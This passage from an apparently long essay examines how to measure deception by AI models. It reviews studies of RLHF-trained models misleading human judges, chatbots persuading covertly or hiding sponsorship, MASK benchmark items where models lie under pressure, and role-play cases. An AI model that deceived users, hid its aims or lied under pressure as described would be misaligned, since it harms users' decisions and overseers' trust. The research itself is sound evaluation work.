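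This depends partly on how the formula measures distance. A logarithmic measure, which penalises confident errors more heavily, would put the user 3 bits from the truth before the conversation and about 4.5 bits afterwards. But a long enough list of correct answers would outweigh the false one on that measure too. Reporting each question separately is safer, because being told the right interest rate does not compensate a user who pays an unexpected withdrawal fee. Testers still have to score competing answers to the same question together, as with the three types of female in Fallis and Lewis's example.

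A false belief that the user already holds also adds nothing to the score. If the user arrives certain that withdrawals are free when there is a fee, the gap is 1 at the start. It is still 1 at the end if the assistant agrees, changes the subject or fails to mention the fee, so the score is zero in all three cases, although agreeing may have stopped the user from checking.

This happens in one of the paper's examples. A fund-raiser talks warmly about a planned community kitchen in Kenya and never mentions that the charity has yet to help 100 children. Abdulhai and colleagues write that the donor "develops faulty beliefs" through this omission, and the dialogue gets a score of 0.25. But according to the recorded beliefs, the donor already believed before the conversation that the charity had helped 100 children. The score comes entirely from two other beliefs the donor supposedly formed, that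 the charity had high administrative costs and that it was not going to build the kitchen. Both were false, but they make the charity look worse, which is the opposite of what the fund-raiser was trying to do. The second is also implausible after a conversation that was mostly about the kitchen.

Comparing the conversation with a control in which the assistant corrects the user would reveal the harm. Suppose the user is certain that withdrawals are free, and the correction lowers their confidence from 1 to 0.1. Then the assistant that agreed left the user 0.9 further from the truth than a correction would have.

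Dividing by the number of turns creates another problem. A false claim that takes two turns to establish scores a fifth as much if eight turns of harmless chat follow it. If Allan Brooks became more confident that OpenAI had received a report, the formula would have divided that increase by the number of turns in a conversation that lasted weeks.

### Whether a language model can stand in for the user

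Testers can cheaply run thousands of conversations with simulated listeners without misleading any real person. The results are useful only if people would form roughly the same beliefs in the same conversations.

People believe much of what assistants tell them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave participants 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. Participants answered and rated their confidence, discussed five of the questions with an assistant for up to five minutes each, and then answered again. The researchers secretly assigned each participant an assistant that argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The fifth conversation tested how much the participant still relied on it.

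When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time, while the one that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time. This measures induced false belief more directly than anything in the dialogues between models, because people stated their own beliefs and every question had a known answer.

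This is also a reason not to measure harm with a single naive listener. A listener that accepts nearly every claim would overstate the harm to most of these people, most of all to those who could check the results. A tester would need to know whether users find out when the assistant is wrong.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, hired 35 people to judge a model's answers to questions about long stories. They compared the model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method that rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve of. Each judge had three minutes to decide, using the story, two possible answers and the model's argument for one of them. The judges accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% afterwards, although the model had barely become more accurate.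 With a different reward, the share rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The study did not need to record the judges' prior beliefs, because the model before RLHF served as the control.

Three other studies from 2026 compared simulated listeners with people directly. In the first, *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 tried to change people's minds about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid", and participants rated their agreement after every message. About half of the participants hardly changed their ratings. The rest shifted a lot early on and then moved partway back. Ordinary language models playing the listener did not behave like this. On a 100-point scale of how human the listener seemed, they scored about 64, compared with 80 for real people. A simulator that explicitly tracked related beliefs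 and updated their probabilities scored 81. An LLM judge gave these scores, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison with what particular people went on to believe. But the choice of simulator also changed which models looked most persuasive, so it could also change a ranking of assistants by deceptiveness.

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared models with individual people. It recorded how 391 people in the UK changed their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs after reading Reddit comments, and had six models imitate each person. When the models knew a person's actual starting view, five of the six had no significant overall bias, though they missed individuals' final views by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. When the models had to guess the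 starting view from details such as age and personality, the simulations failed. The models also changed their views more often than people did, but by smaller amounts.

That last difference matters for deception. If a false claim completely convinces 10 people in 100 and leaves the other 90 unmoved, while each of 100 simulated listeners becomes 10 percentage points more confident in it, the average shift is the same in both groups. But the claim has badly misled ten people in the first group and perhaps nobody in the second.

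Models are also persuaded by different things than people are. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, found that models and people agreed only slightly about which arguments change minds, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.079 and 0.178. New information and assertive language swayed people more than models, while models gave too much weight to signs of credibility and to formatting. An assistant that misleads people by sounding sure of itself could therefore look safer in simulation than it is.

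These three studies mostly concern opinions. A model may be better at predicting whether someone will believe a plain statement about a bank fee, but this needs to be checked. Researchers could reasonably give simulated listeners the starting beliefs of real users, run many conversations to find the suspicious ones, and then test those on people.

Questioning people has drawbacks too. If a tester had interrupted Brooks to ask how sure he was that OpenAI had received a report, the question might have made him doubt it. Most studies ask only after the conversation ends. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative dialogues with 1,035 participants, notes that ratings taken immediately afterwards may reflect "transient compliance" instead of a lasting change of mind.

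### Honest mistakes

Suppose two assistants tell a user that withdrawals are free. One has copied an outdated page from the bank's website, and the other is following the bank's instruction to hide the fee. If the user's belief that withdrawals are free rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in both cases, any measure that depends only on the outcome will give the two assistants the same score, however accurately it records belief.

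Yet better sources would fix the first assistant but not the second, which is the only one that deserves to be accused of deception. One solution is to report conduct separately, as *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) does for manipulation in experiments in the UK, the US and India. It measures a model's "propensity" to use manipulative techniques separately from its "efficacy", meaning how far it changes people's beliefs and behaviour.

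The RLHF study's results depend heavily on what information was available during training. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique by three other researchers in ICLR Blogposts, reports that the training code cut the stories off so early that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model, which scored the answers during training, did not see the stories at all. Training could therefore teach the model only to sound right. When the critics corrected these faults in one of the three set-ups and switched to a newer model, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% with no sign of the original problem. They did not repeat the test with human judges. The finding that people accepted more wrong answers therefore stands, but it is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect.

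It is also unclear whether that model's behavior was deception. The model often had no way of knowing the right answer, so under the traditional philosophical definition it did not lie about the answer. But the critics also say it hid its ignorance with made-up quotations, which is worse than an honest guess. The FTC's reasonable-basis rule fits this case well, because someone who argues confidently implies that they have read the relevant part of the story.

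Testers can separate some avoidable falsehoods from honest mistakes by telling the same model to be accurate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. When GPT-4o argued for the theory, it raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale, and 22.8% of its relevant factual claims were false. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, the share of false claims fell to 5.9% and the rise in belief to 4.55 points. Most of the falsehoods were evidently avoidable, so they were not honest mistakes. This was an extreme case, because the researchers had instructed the model to persuade people, and the newer GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote the theories. But testers could use the same comparison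 on ordinary conversations, and count a false belief as avoidable if it disappears when the model is told to be accurate.

An automated fact-check rated 91% of the participants' theories as false, yet mostly accurate claims still made people more confident in them. The inaccurate claims could explain some of this increase, and palters could explain some too, if GPT-4o selected true statements that suggested a false conclusion.

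### Questions with no agreed answer

Every score so far requires somebody to decide what is true. That is easy for a withdrawal fee and harder for the effect of diet on energy. In one of Abdulhai and colleagues' nutrition dialogues, the researchers stipulate that giving up all carbohydrates boosts energy, although this is false in their standard list of facts. When the nutritionist says that a balanced diet with carbohydrates gives steadier energy, they class the remark as misleading. For many questions people ask assistants, such as whether to support a policy, testers could not stipulate an answer without imposing their own opinion.

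Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, proposes a standard that avoids this. A statement is deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to move the addressee's beliefs further from those "she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions". A person is in semi-ideal conditions if she has been shown all the available information relevant to the question and has had enough time to think about it, given its difficulty. "Available" means available to humanity as a whole, for example on the public internet. The conditions are *semi*-ideal because she does not have to reason well or draw the right conclusions. Tarsney chose these conditions so that researchers could approximate them and see what people believe.

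For example, suppose a user thinks there is a 30% chance that a supplement would help them sleep, and would put it at 60% after studying the evidence. An assistant that lowers the user's estimate to 20% has deceived them, but one that raises it to 50% has not. An assistant that raises it to 95% has also deceived them, because their estimate is now 35 points away from 60% instead of 30. An assistant can therefore deceive by overselling something that the user would have come to accept anyway.

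Tarsney's definition compares what a user believes with what they would believe after reading all the evidence, so nobody else has to decide whether, for example, a supplement works. Tarsney sees this as an advantage, because the alternative is to judge assistants by the beliefs of their developers or regulators. A standard that aimed only to give people justified beliefs would also let an assistant hide evidence of a vaccine's side effects to keep them from wrongly concluding that the vaccine is unsafe. But under Tarsney's definition, an assistant deceives a user even when it convinces them of the truth with an honest argument, if they would still have believed something false after reading all the evidence. It makes more sense to measure beliefs against the facts where those are settled, and to keep Tarsney's standard for questions where they are not.

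The definition does not require any belief or intention on the assistant's part, so it also counts honest mistakes. Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that such behavioural definitions include simple and less dangerous cases along with strategic deception. This is a good objection if the aim is to find systems that scheme against people, but it carries less weight if the aim is to find out what has happened to users.

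To apply the definition, researchers would compare people's initial beliefs, their beliefs after talking to the assistant, and the beliefs they endorse in something close to semi-ideal conditions. Tarsney concedes that this is "not remotely realistic to do at scale", because testing even one model would take thousands of hours of human work and companies release many variants. That may be too pessimistic for a limited set of questions. The third measurement does not depend on the assistant, so a panel that had studied a question carefully could provide a standard for every model until the evidence changed. But that standard would be an average, so it might be wrong for a user whose values or background differed from the panel's.

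The conspiracy study comes close to this design. In its first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without most of its safeguards, belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points after the model argued for it. The researchers then told participants that the model had misled them, and another conversation corrected its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. If the final ratings are close to what people would believe under semi-ideal conditions, the first conversation was deceptive on Tarsney's definition.

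They may not be very close. The correction was a short, one-sided argument from a language model, and the same experiment found that such arguments shift belief about as far in either direction. Some participants may also have rated the theory lower because they were annoyed at having been misled. A better test would give a separate group several hours with material from both sides. Nobody can read everything on the public internet about chemtrails, so somebody would still have to choose the material, and that choice would bring back some of the outside judgement that Tarsney wanted to avoid. Letting participants do their own searching would reduce this influence but make the standard less uniform.

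The wording of the question can also make the result ambiguous. *The Hidden Puppet Master* included the statement "AI can provide emotional support", which one person might take to mean that a chatbot can cheer them up and another that it can replace a friend. If a participant's agreement rises from 40 to 60, the conversation may have changed their view of AI or only their reading of the sentence. Testers can reduce this problem by asking a more specific question, such as whether talking to a chatbot for a month would make the user feel less lonely. Specific questions are also more likely to have answers that can be checked.

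## Measuring whether the false belief changed the user's choice

A user can be wrong about a bank's withdrawal fee and open an account they would have opened anyway. The added condition excludes such cases by requiring that the user would have chosen differently without the false belief. Nobody can observe this counterfactual directly, because a user who heard a false claim before choosing cannot choose again without having heard it.

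Testers can estimate how many choices a claim changed by deciding at random which users hear it. The users who hear the claim and those who don't will be alike on average, so any difference in their choices larger than chance would produce must come from the claim. But the experiment doesn't identify which users changed their choices.

### From a group to one person

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2019) ran an experiment of this kind in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*. They asked nearly 2,000 American adults about privacy and pretended to calculate a "privacy propensity score" from the answers. They then told participants that they had been enrolled in a data protection plan, which would be free at first and then charged monthly. The neutral version let people accept or decline immediately. The mild version recommended accepting and added extra steps for people who declined. The aggressive version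 also made them go through pages about identity theft.

| Version | Accepted the plan | Share of acceptances due to the design |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11.3% | |
| Mild | 25.8% | 56% |
| Aggressive | 41.9% | 73% |

The last column follows from the other figures. If p₀ is the acceptance rate under the neutral design and p₁ the rate under the suspect one, then p₀ of the acceptances would have happened anyway and p₁ − p₀ are due to the design. As a share of all acceptances, that is

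(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = 1 − p₀/p₁,

which exceeds one half exactly when p₁ is more than twice p₀. This is Luguri and Strahilevitz's doubling rule. One half matters because civil courts usually decide disputed facts by asking what is more likely than not.

The formula assumes that the suspect design doesn't cause anyone to decline who would have accepted the neutral offer. Suppose that 5 people in 100 would have accepted the neutral offer but declined the mild version because it was too pushy. Then only 6.3 of the 25.8 acceptances would have happened anyway, and the design caused 76% of them instead of 56%. The formula therefore gives the minimum share of acceptances that the design caused, and a design that fails the doubling test may still have caused most of its acceptances. In an extreme case, a false claim could lead ten people to accept and ten others to decline, which would leave the acceptance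 rate unchanged even though twenty people had changed their choice.

Even an accurate share gives only a probability for any one customer, and other facts about that customer can raise or lower it. For example, someone who had been comparing data protection plans for weeks would probably have accepted the neutral offer too.

Occasionally the circumstances of a purchase leave little doubt that a false belief changed the customer's choice. In a 2019 complaint, the FTC alleged that Office Depot offered free computer "health checks" that recommended repairs if the customer had reported a problem, such as a slow computer or pop-up advertisements, regardless of what the scan found. A customer who paid to remove a virus from a clean computer would hardly have paid if they had known it was clean. Office Depot and its software supplier agreed to pay $35 million in total, without admitting wrongdoing.

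What people do after a purchase can also be evidence. Cyberspace.com mailed checks with fine print on the back, and cashing one signed the recipient up for a monthly internet subscription. Hundreds of thousands of people and small businesses cashed them, but fewer than 1% ever used the service. A federal appeals court found this "highly probative" evidence that most had not realised they were buying anything. For an assistant, the nearest equivalent would be many users cancelling once they learned the truth, although people also cancel for other reasons.

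### Whether the false belief was the cause

A design can change what people choose without misleading them. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's second experiment, hidden information and trick questions were among the most effective designs, and both can cause false beliefs. But obstruction, which only makes refusing tedious, was also very effective. Messages urging people to act immediately made no difference, so a shop's fake deadline might deceive customers without increasing sales.

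An assistant's false claim likewise comes with a tone, a length and an air of thoroughness, any of which could affect the user. Testers can separate the belief from the rest by adding a group that hears the false claim and then a correction before choosing. In this invented example, an assistant recommends a savings account that charges for withdrawals:

| What the assistant says about withdrawals | Users who open the account |
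|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% |
| They are free (false) | 30% |
| They are free, followed by a correction before the user decides | 14% |

The false claim raises the rate by 18 points, which would account for 60% of the acceptances. The users in the last row heard the same claim in the same friendly tone, but only 14% opened the account. Most of the increase therefore depended on users still believing the claim when they chose. The remaining 2 points could come from the tone, from people who missed the correction, or from chance. With 400 users in each group, the 95% confidence interval for that difference would run from about −3 to +7 points.

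However, a correction can also make users doubt the assistant's true statement that the account pays 4% interest, because it shows them that the assistant was wrong about something. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) measured the effect of distrust in an experiment in which 2,144 Americans each talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short message describing the model as biased against the participant's party reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%, although the message did not correct any facts about the economy. Participants who saw the message also pushed back more in the conversation.

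Other warnings have less effect. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories, told some participants that the AI would try to persuade them. Their belief still fell by 9.1 points, and the warning did not detectably weaken the effect. Perhaps people mind an assistant's bias more than its attempts to persuade them.

Testers could check for distrust with a fourth group, in which the assistant makes the same false claim about withdrawals but corrects only an irrelevant mistake, such as the year the bank was founded. If 29% of this group open the account, distrust explains very little of the 16-point drop that followed the original correction. If only 20% do, distrust probably explains 10 of those points, and learning about the fee only 6.

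*Just the Facts* uses a similar method to find out what makes its conversations work, removing or changing one ingredient at a time. Only the version without evidence or reasoned counterargument lost most of its effect. Testers could remove an assistant's false claims in the same way, as advertising researchers do with tombstone advertisements.

The phrase "without the false belief" is also ambiguous. It could describe a user who knows that withdrawals cost money or one who has never thought about them. The correction group shows what informed users would do, while the group that heard nothing shows what users do when the assistant does not raise the subject. For omissions, only the comparison with informed users makes sense. If most people assume that withdrawals are free, 30% of them might open the account when the assistant says nothing about the fee, and only a comparison with users who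 were told about it would show how many opened the account because of that assumption.

### Assistants and real decisions

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested AI assistants in a bookshop. They asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of about 5,500. A program had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Participants used either a search page or an assistant running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

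| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

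Compared with the neutral assistant, the assistant told to persuade passes the doubling test, since about 56% of its users' sponsored choices were due to persuasion. The assistant told to hide its aim fails, at 34%, although its instructions were the most deceptive. It held back to avoid notice, for example by giving the other books fuller descriptions. However, the neutral assistant still listed sponsored books first. If the baseline is instead the 20% of choices that would be sponsored by chance, the assistant told to hide its aim just passes.

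If a false belief changed these choices, the most likely one is that the assistant was giving impartial advice. Fabrications were only 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of other books. Much more often, the assistants added caveats to their descriptions of the other books or described them blandly.

The warning and the labels should have corrected that belief before participants chose, yet they reduced sponsored choices by only 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Either the belief mattered little or the correction did not work. Participants were poor at identifying promoted books even when the books were labeled, which suggests that many did not connect the labels with the advice. A tester who uses a correction therefore has to check that users understood and believed it. The safest time to ask is after they have chosen,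 because asking earlier could influence the choice.

Salvi and colleagues also let participants swap their book for $1, then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. After the disclosure, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had used a persuasive assistant, and by a non-significant 1.2 points in the search group. Only about a third had kept their book at first, so a 5-point drop means that roughly one in seven of those people changed their minds. This doesn't show how many would have picked a different book if they had known about the sponsorship when choosing. Someone could keep a book because they had become attached to it, or take the dollar because they were annoyed at the assistant.

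Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* covered more serious subjects with 10,101 participants. Some talked to a model that argued for or against a policy, for one of two investments or for one of two food supplements. Others read cards with similar arguments. Participants could then act on their views, for example by signing a petition, investing part of a bonus payment or giving up part of it for a trial of the supplement. They did not know that the funds, supplements and campaign groups were invented.

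The effects on actions did not always match the effects on beliefs. Conversations about policy made people more likely than the cards did to agree to sign a petition, and conversations about investments made them more likely to stake their bonus. Conversations about supplements changed people's preferences but had no significant effect on whether they asked for a trial or wanted to consult an adviser. Testers therefore cannot assume that changing a belief will change a choice.

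Manipulative language does not show that a user's choice changed either. When the researchers told the model to use tactics such as appeals to fear and guilt, it used them in 30.3% of its replies about policy, compared with 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive. But it was not significantly better at changing policy views or getting petitions signed when told to use the tactics.

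The study's figures also cannot be used directly in the doubling rule. The cards were deliberately one-sided, so they were not a neutral baseline. The results are odds ratios, which can exceed two even when the rate has not doubled. If 40% of one group and 60% of another sign a petition, the odds ratio is 2.25, but the second group's rate is only 1.5 times the first's.

Other experiments show that assistants can affect what people do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that models got people to give more real money to charity than expert human persuaders did, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reported sizable effects on political behaviour. Neither result measures deception, because people may have been persuaded by accurate arguments.

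### Covert influence with little effect

Most of these experiments put people in a conversation designed to influence them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second had an unmodified chatbot. The third had the unmodified chatbot and then one openly persuasive conversation.

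The covert chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. This comparison can't show whether hiding an argument makes it weaker, because the open conversation was about the policy, while the covert chatbot had to wait for someone to mention it. But the difference suggests that experiments with assigned conversations exaggerate how much chatbots change opinions in everyday use. Tadepalli (2026) argues more broadly in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects in studies have not appeared in the real world.

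Users of the covert chatbot presumably thought that it had no agenda. If so, it induced a false belief and would count as deceptive under the 2019 and 2021 definition. A test that also required a change of opinion would detect almost no deception. That result would accurately reflect the small harm to people's political views, but it would be a poor reason to approve of the chatbot. Its makers set out to influence users secretly, and the same method might work better on a subject that users discuss every day.

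A small effect is also hard to rule out. An experiment would need about 39,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 51%. A company with ten million users could change the views of 100,000 of them and still pass a test with a few thousand participants. Finding no changed choice is therefore weak evidence that there was none, unless the experiment was large enough to detect one.

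The result also depends on which choice the testers measure. Some users might have stopped using the chatbot if they had known it was arguing against them. For those users, the false belief changed their choice about whether to keep using it for eight weeks. An experiment could measure this by telling a random half of the users about the hidden instruction and comparing how many in each half stop using the chatbot.

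### Whether to require a changed choice

Requiring that the false belief change the user's choice focuses the measurement on falsehoods that people act on. Choices are also easier to observe than beliefs, because a choice such as a purchase leaves a record.

One objection is that some false beliefs matter without changing any decision. Suppose an assistant tells a grieving user that their father felt no pain before he died, when the medical report it was given says he did. The user may have nothing to decide, but many people would want the truth and would feel wronged if they found out they hadn't been told it. The requirement also misses false beliefs that affect a decision only later. Someone who gets a false account of a drug interaction may not take the two drugs together until the next year, after the experiment has ended.

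The requirement can also fail when there are several false claims. Suppose an assistant falsely tells a user that an account has free withdrawals and no monthly charge, and either claim alone would have persuaded the user to open it. Correcting only one claim would not change the user's choice, so neither false belief meets the requirement by itself, even though the user would have refused the account if they had known both facts. To catch this, testers have to correct the claims together as well as separately.

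Many theories of manipulation are also wider than the requirement because they cover influence that creates no false belief. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. Robert Noggle argues that a manipulator induces a "faulty mental state", such as a false belief or misplaced guilt. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* draws on both theories and treats deception as a special case of manipulation. The paper counts manipulation as a harm in itself, whether or not it succeeds, because it bypasses a person's ability to reason.

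Commercial steering can be hard to classify. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) points out that an accurate, balanced answer can still lead the user towards what a sponsor is selling. Advice to "check reviews before buying" could be neutral or could promote a particular review site. If testers counted every changed choice as deception, they would catch commercial steering, but they would also mislabel good advice, which changes choices too.

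A test of deception should therefore still require a false belief, but the case for also requiring that the belief change each user's choice is much weaker. It makes more sense to estimate how often a false belief changes choices in a group and use that estimate to judge how serious the deception is. This is close to materiality in consumer law, which depends on whether a claim is likely to affect decisions.

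### When the assistant makes the choice

Some assistants, usually called agents, buy things for the user. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a study of when agents should buy without asking, uses a prompt in which the user has delegated a purchase and does not want to be disturbed unless truly necessary. The user may then have no belief about the product until after the purchase, in which case no false belief could have changed the choice of product.

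The agent can itself be misled. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that an "Overall Pick" tag made shopping agents much more likely to select a product, while a "Sponsored" tag made them less likely to do so. A shop that put the "Overall Pick" tag on a product that had not earned it would mislead the agent, and the user would pay for a product chosen on false information. The agent would not deceive the user merely by buying the product, but it might pass on the false claim when it reported the purchase.

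Testers also cannot treat the agent's selection as a measure of the user's interests, as *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) warns. The paper argues for studying the questions an agent asks as well as its answers. An agent that asks about delivery speed but never about price could steer the user towards an expensive shop without saying anything false.

The user still makes some choices, such as whether to delegate the purchase and whether to keep what the agent bought. Suppose an agent books a hotel that pays it a commission and reports that this was the best value, although a similar room nearby cost $30 less. Testers could give half the users this report and the other half an accurate one. If 5% cancel after the false report and 25% after the accurate one, at least 20 users in 100 kept the booking because of the false report. If the booking was non-refundable,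 hardly anyone in either group could cancel, and the test would show no changed choice even though the users had overpaid by the same $30.

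## Attributing belief and intent to the model

Testers can ask users what they believe and watch what they choose. They have a much harder time finding out whether an assistant believed its statement was false or meant it to mislead, because any answer it gives comes from the same system whose honesty is in doubt. The dark-pattern definition avoids this problem by leaving out the speaker's beliefs and intent, but as a result it does not distinguish deception from honest mistakes.

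### Why the same words can have different explanations

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, compare language models with animals. Biologists can safely assume that an animal wants food, safety and mates, so they can often infer what it believes from what it does. Nobody knows which goals, if any, to assume for a language model. Actions can also reveal a lie, as when a person denies having a key and then unlocks the door, but a model that only converses does nothing that could contradict its words.

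A model may say something false without intending to deceive because it is role-playing. In one honesty test prompt, the model plays a secret service agent who guards documents beneath the White House and has reason to hide a security incident from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that the documents were safe, but it also narrated the scene ("I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight"). It seems to have treated the exchange as fiction, in which case its false statement was no more deceptive than an actor's lines on stage.

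A prompt can also change what a model appears to believe. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. Gemini's claim to be Qwen was false, but it may have been sincere in the only sense that applies to a model. A tester who compared that claim with Gemini's usual answer would wrongly record a lie.

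The format of an answer can mislead testers too. Gemma, a smaller Google model, received a multiple-choice question about viruses from a user who said that the right answer would help them build a bioweapon. The user demanded only a single letter in reply. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then wrote that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. The letter alone would have looked like deception, but the full reply looks more like a refusal adapted to the required format.

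Even a false signal that reliably works may be a habit. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, without any idea of what its owner thinks. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, habit is the more likely explanation. Testers can make similar changes to a model's prompt and see whether its false statements change as they would if the model were following a strategy. This would help them identify strategic deception, which means misleading someone because it serves a goal.

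### Acceptance and intent in a causal model

Another approach defines belief and intent entirely by behaviour. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates definitions from Ward et al.'s *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. Under these definitions, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false. In effect, this replaces belief with acceptance, which means acting as though a proposition were true.

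The definitions apply within a causal model, a diagram of which variables affect which others. One example is a war game between a signaller and an opponent. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. It chooses to defend or retreat, and the opponent then decides whether to attack. The opponent wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 points if the opponent doesn't attack, plus 1 point if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

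The signaller does best by always defending. If it is weak and retreats, the opponent attacks and the signaller gets only 1 point. If it is weak and defends, the opponent holds back, because most defenders are strong, and the signaller gets 2. The weak signaller's defence meets all three conditions for deception:

1. The opponent falsely believes that the signaller is strong. It holds back, as it would have done after observing strength, and it would have attacked after observing weakness.
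2. The signaller intends to make the opponent hold back. If the opponent were certain to hold back anyway, a weak signaller would retreat and get 3 points.
3. The signaller does not believe that it is strong.

The last condition resembles Carson's weaker definition, which requires only that the deceiver not believe the claim. The traditional condition would fail here because acceptance, the behavioural definition of belief, can identify only beliefs that affect what an agent does. The signaller defends whether it is weak or strong, so on this definition it has no belief about its own strength, even though it has just observed it.

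In small games like this one, Sahbane and colleagues could check every possible situation by computer, but a conversation has no list of situations or payoffs to check. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) therefore developed a definition of intention that researchers can also use to infer a language model's intentions from its behaviour. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) gives an example in which a user reports a heart attack and GPT-4 tells them to call an ambulance. If GPT-4 changes its advice when the user says an ambulance is already coming, then by this definition it intended the user to call one.

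A tester could do the same with an assistant that falsely describes a bank account's withdrawals as free. In a second version of the conversation, the user would say that they had already opened the account and could not close it. If the assistant then mentioned the fee, getting the user to open the account was probably a reason for the false claim. A single comparison would be weak evidence, because the new message might also prompt the assistant to discuss how to use the account, including its fees. The tester would need several versions, each giving a different reason why the assistant could no longer influence whether the user opens the account.

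### Answers with and without pressure

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) infer a model's beliefs from how it answers when it has no reason to lie. Each of the test's 1,500 items concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to misstate the fact. Separately, the testers ask about the fact neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. Consistent answers count as the model's belief. An LLM judge extracts the answer from each reply, and a program records a lie if the answer under pressure contradicts the belief.

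This test separates lies from ignorance, which a score based only on the user's beliefs cannot do. If a model gives the same wrong poverty rate with and without pressure, the test records an error but not a lie. Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of items with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but tended to lie more. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the rates are weak evidence about current assistants.

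MASK is weaker on intent. Its definition of a lie includes the intention that someone believe the statement, but Ren and colleagues write that this intention is "built into the fabric of the examples" and that they do not check for it. Some examples involve text meant for other people, such as press statements. A model that writes a false press statement on request may help deceive the public, but it doesn't deceive the user who asked for it. The test also counts only explicit falsehoods, not omissions, so it would miss Mary's palter about Valentino's illness.

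The White House prompt comes from MASK, and role-play may explain many of MASK's other results. Smith and colleagues asked Google's models whether MASK's prompts resembled prompts from real use. Most of the models rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications, and Gemini 2.5 Pro often attributed them to an AI safety researcher. The question itself may have led to these responses, so they do not show that the models recognized anything unusual while answering the MASK prompts.

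Some evidence suggests that models can recognise these answers as false. When Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o to step out of its role and say whether it had lied, its replies matched the test's labels 83.6% of the time. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), models estimated how likely their own answers were to be true, outside the context that had produced them. Two models gave their deceptive answers scores between 0.16 and 0.56, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for other answers. These results make simple error a less likely explanation, but they do not rule out role-play, because a model that had been playing a role could also recognise its answers as false once outside that role.

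### Hard questions and easier ones

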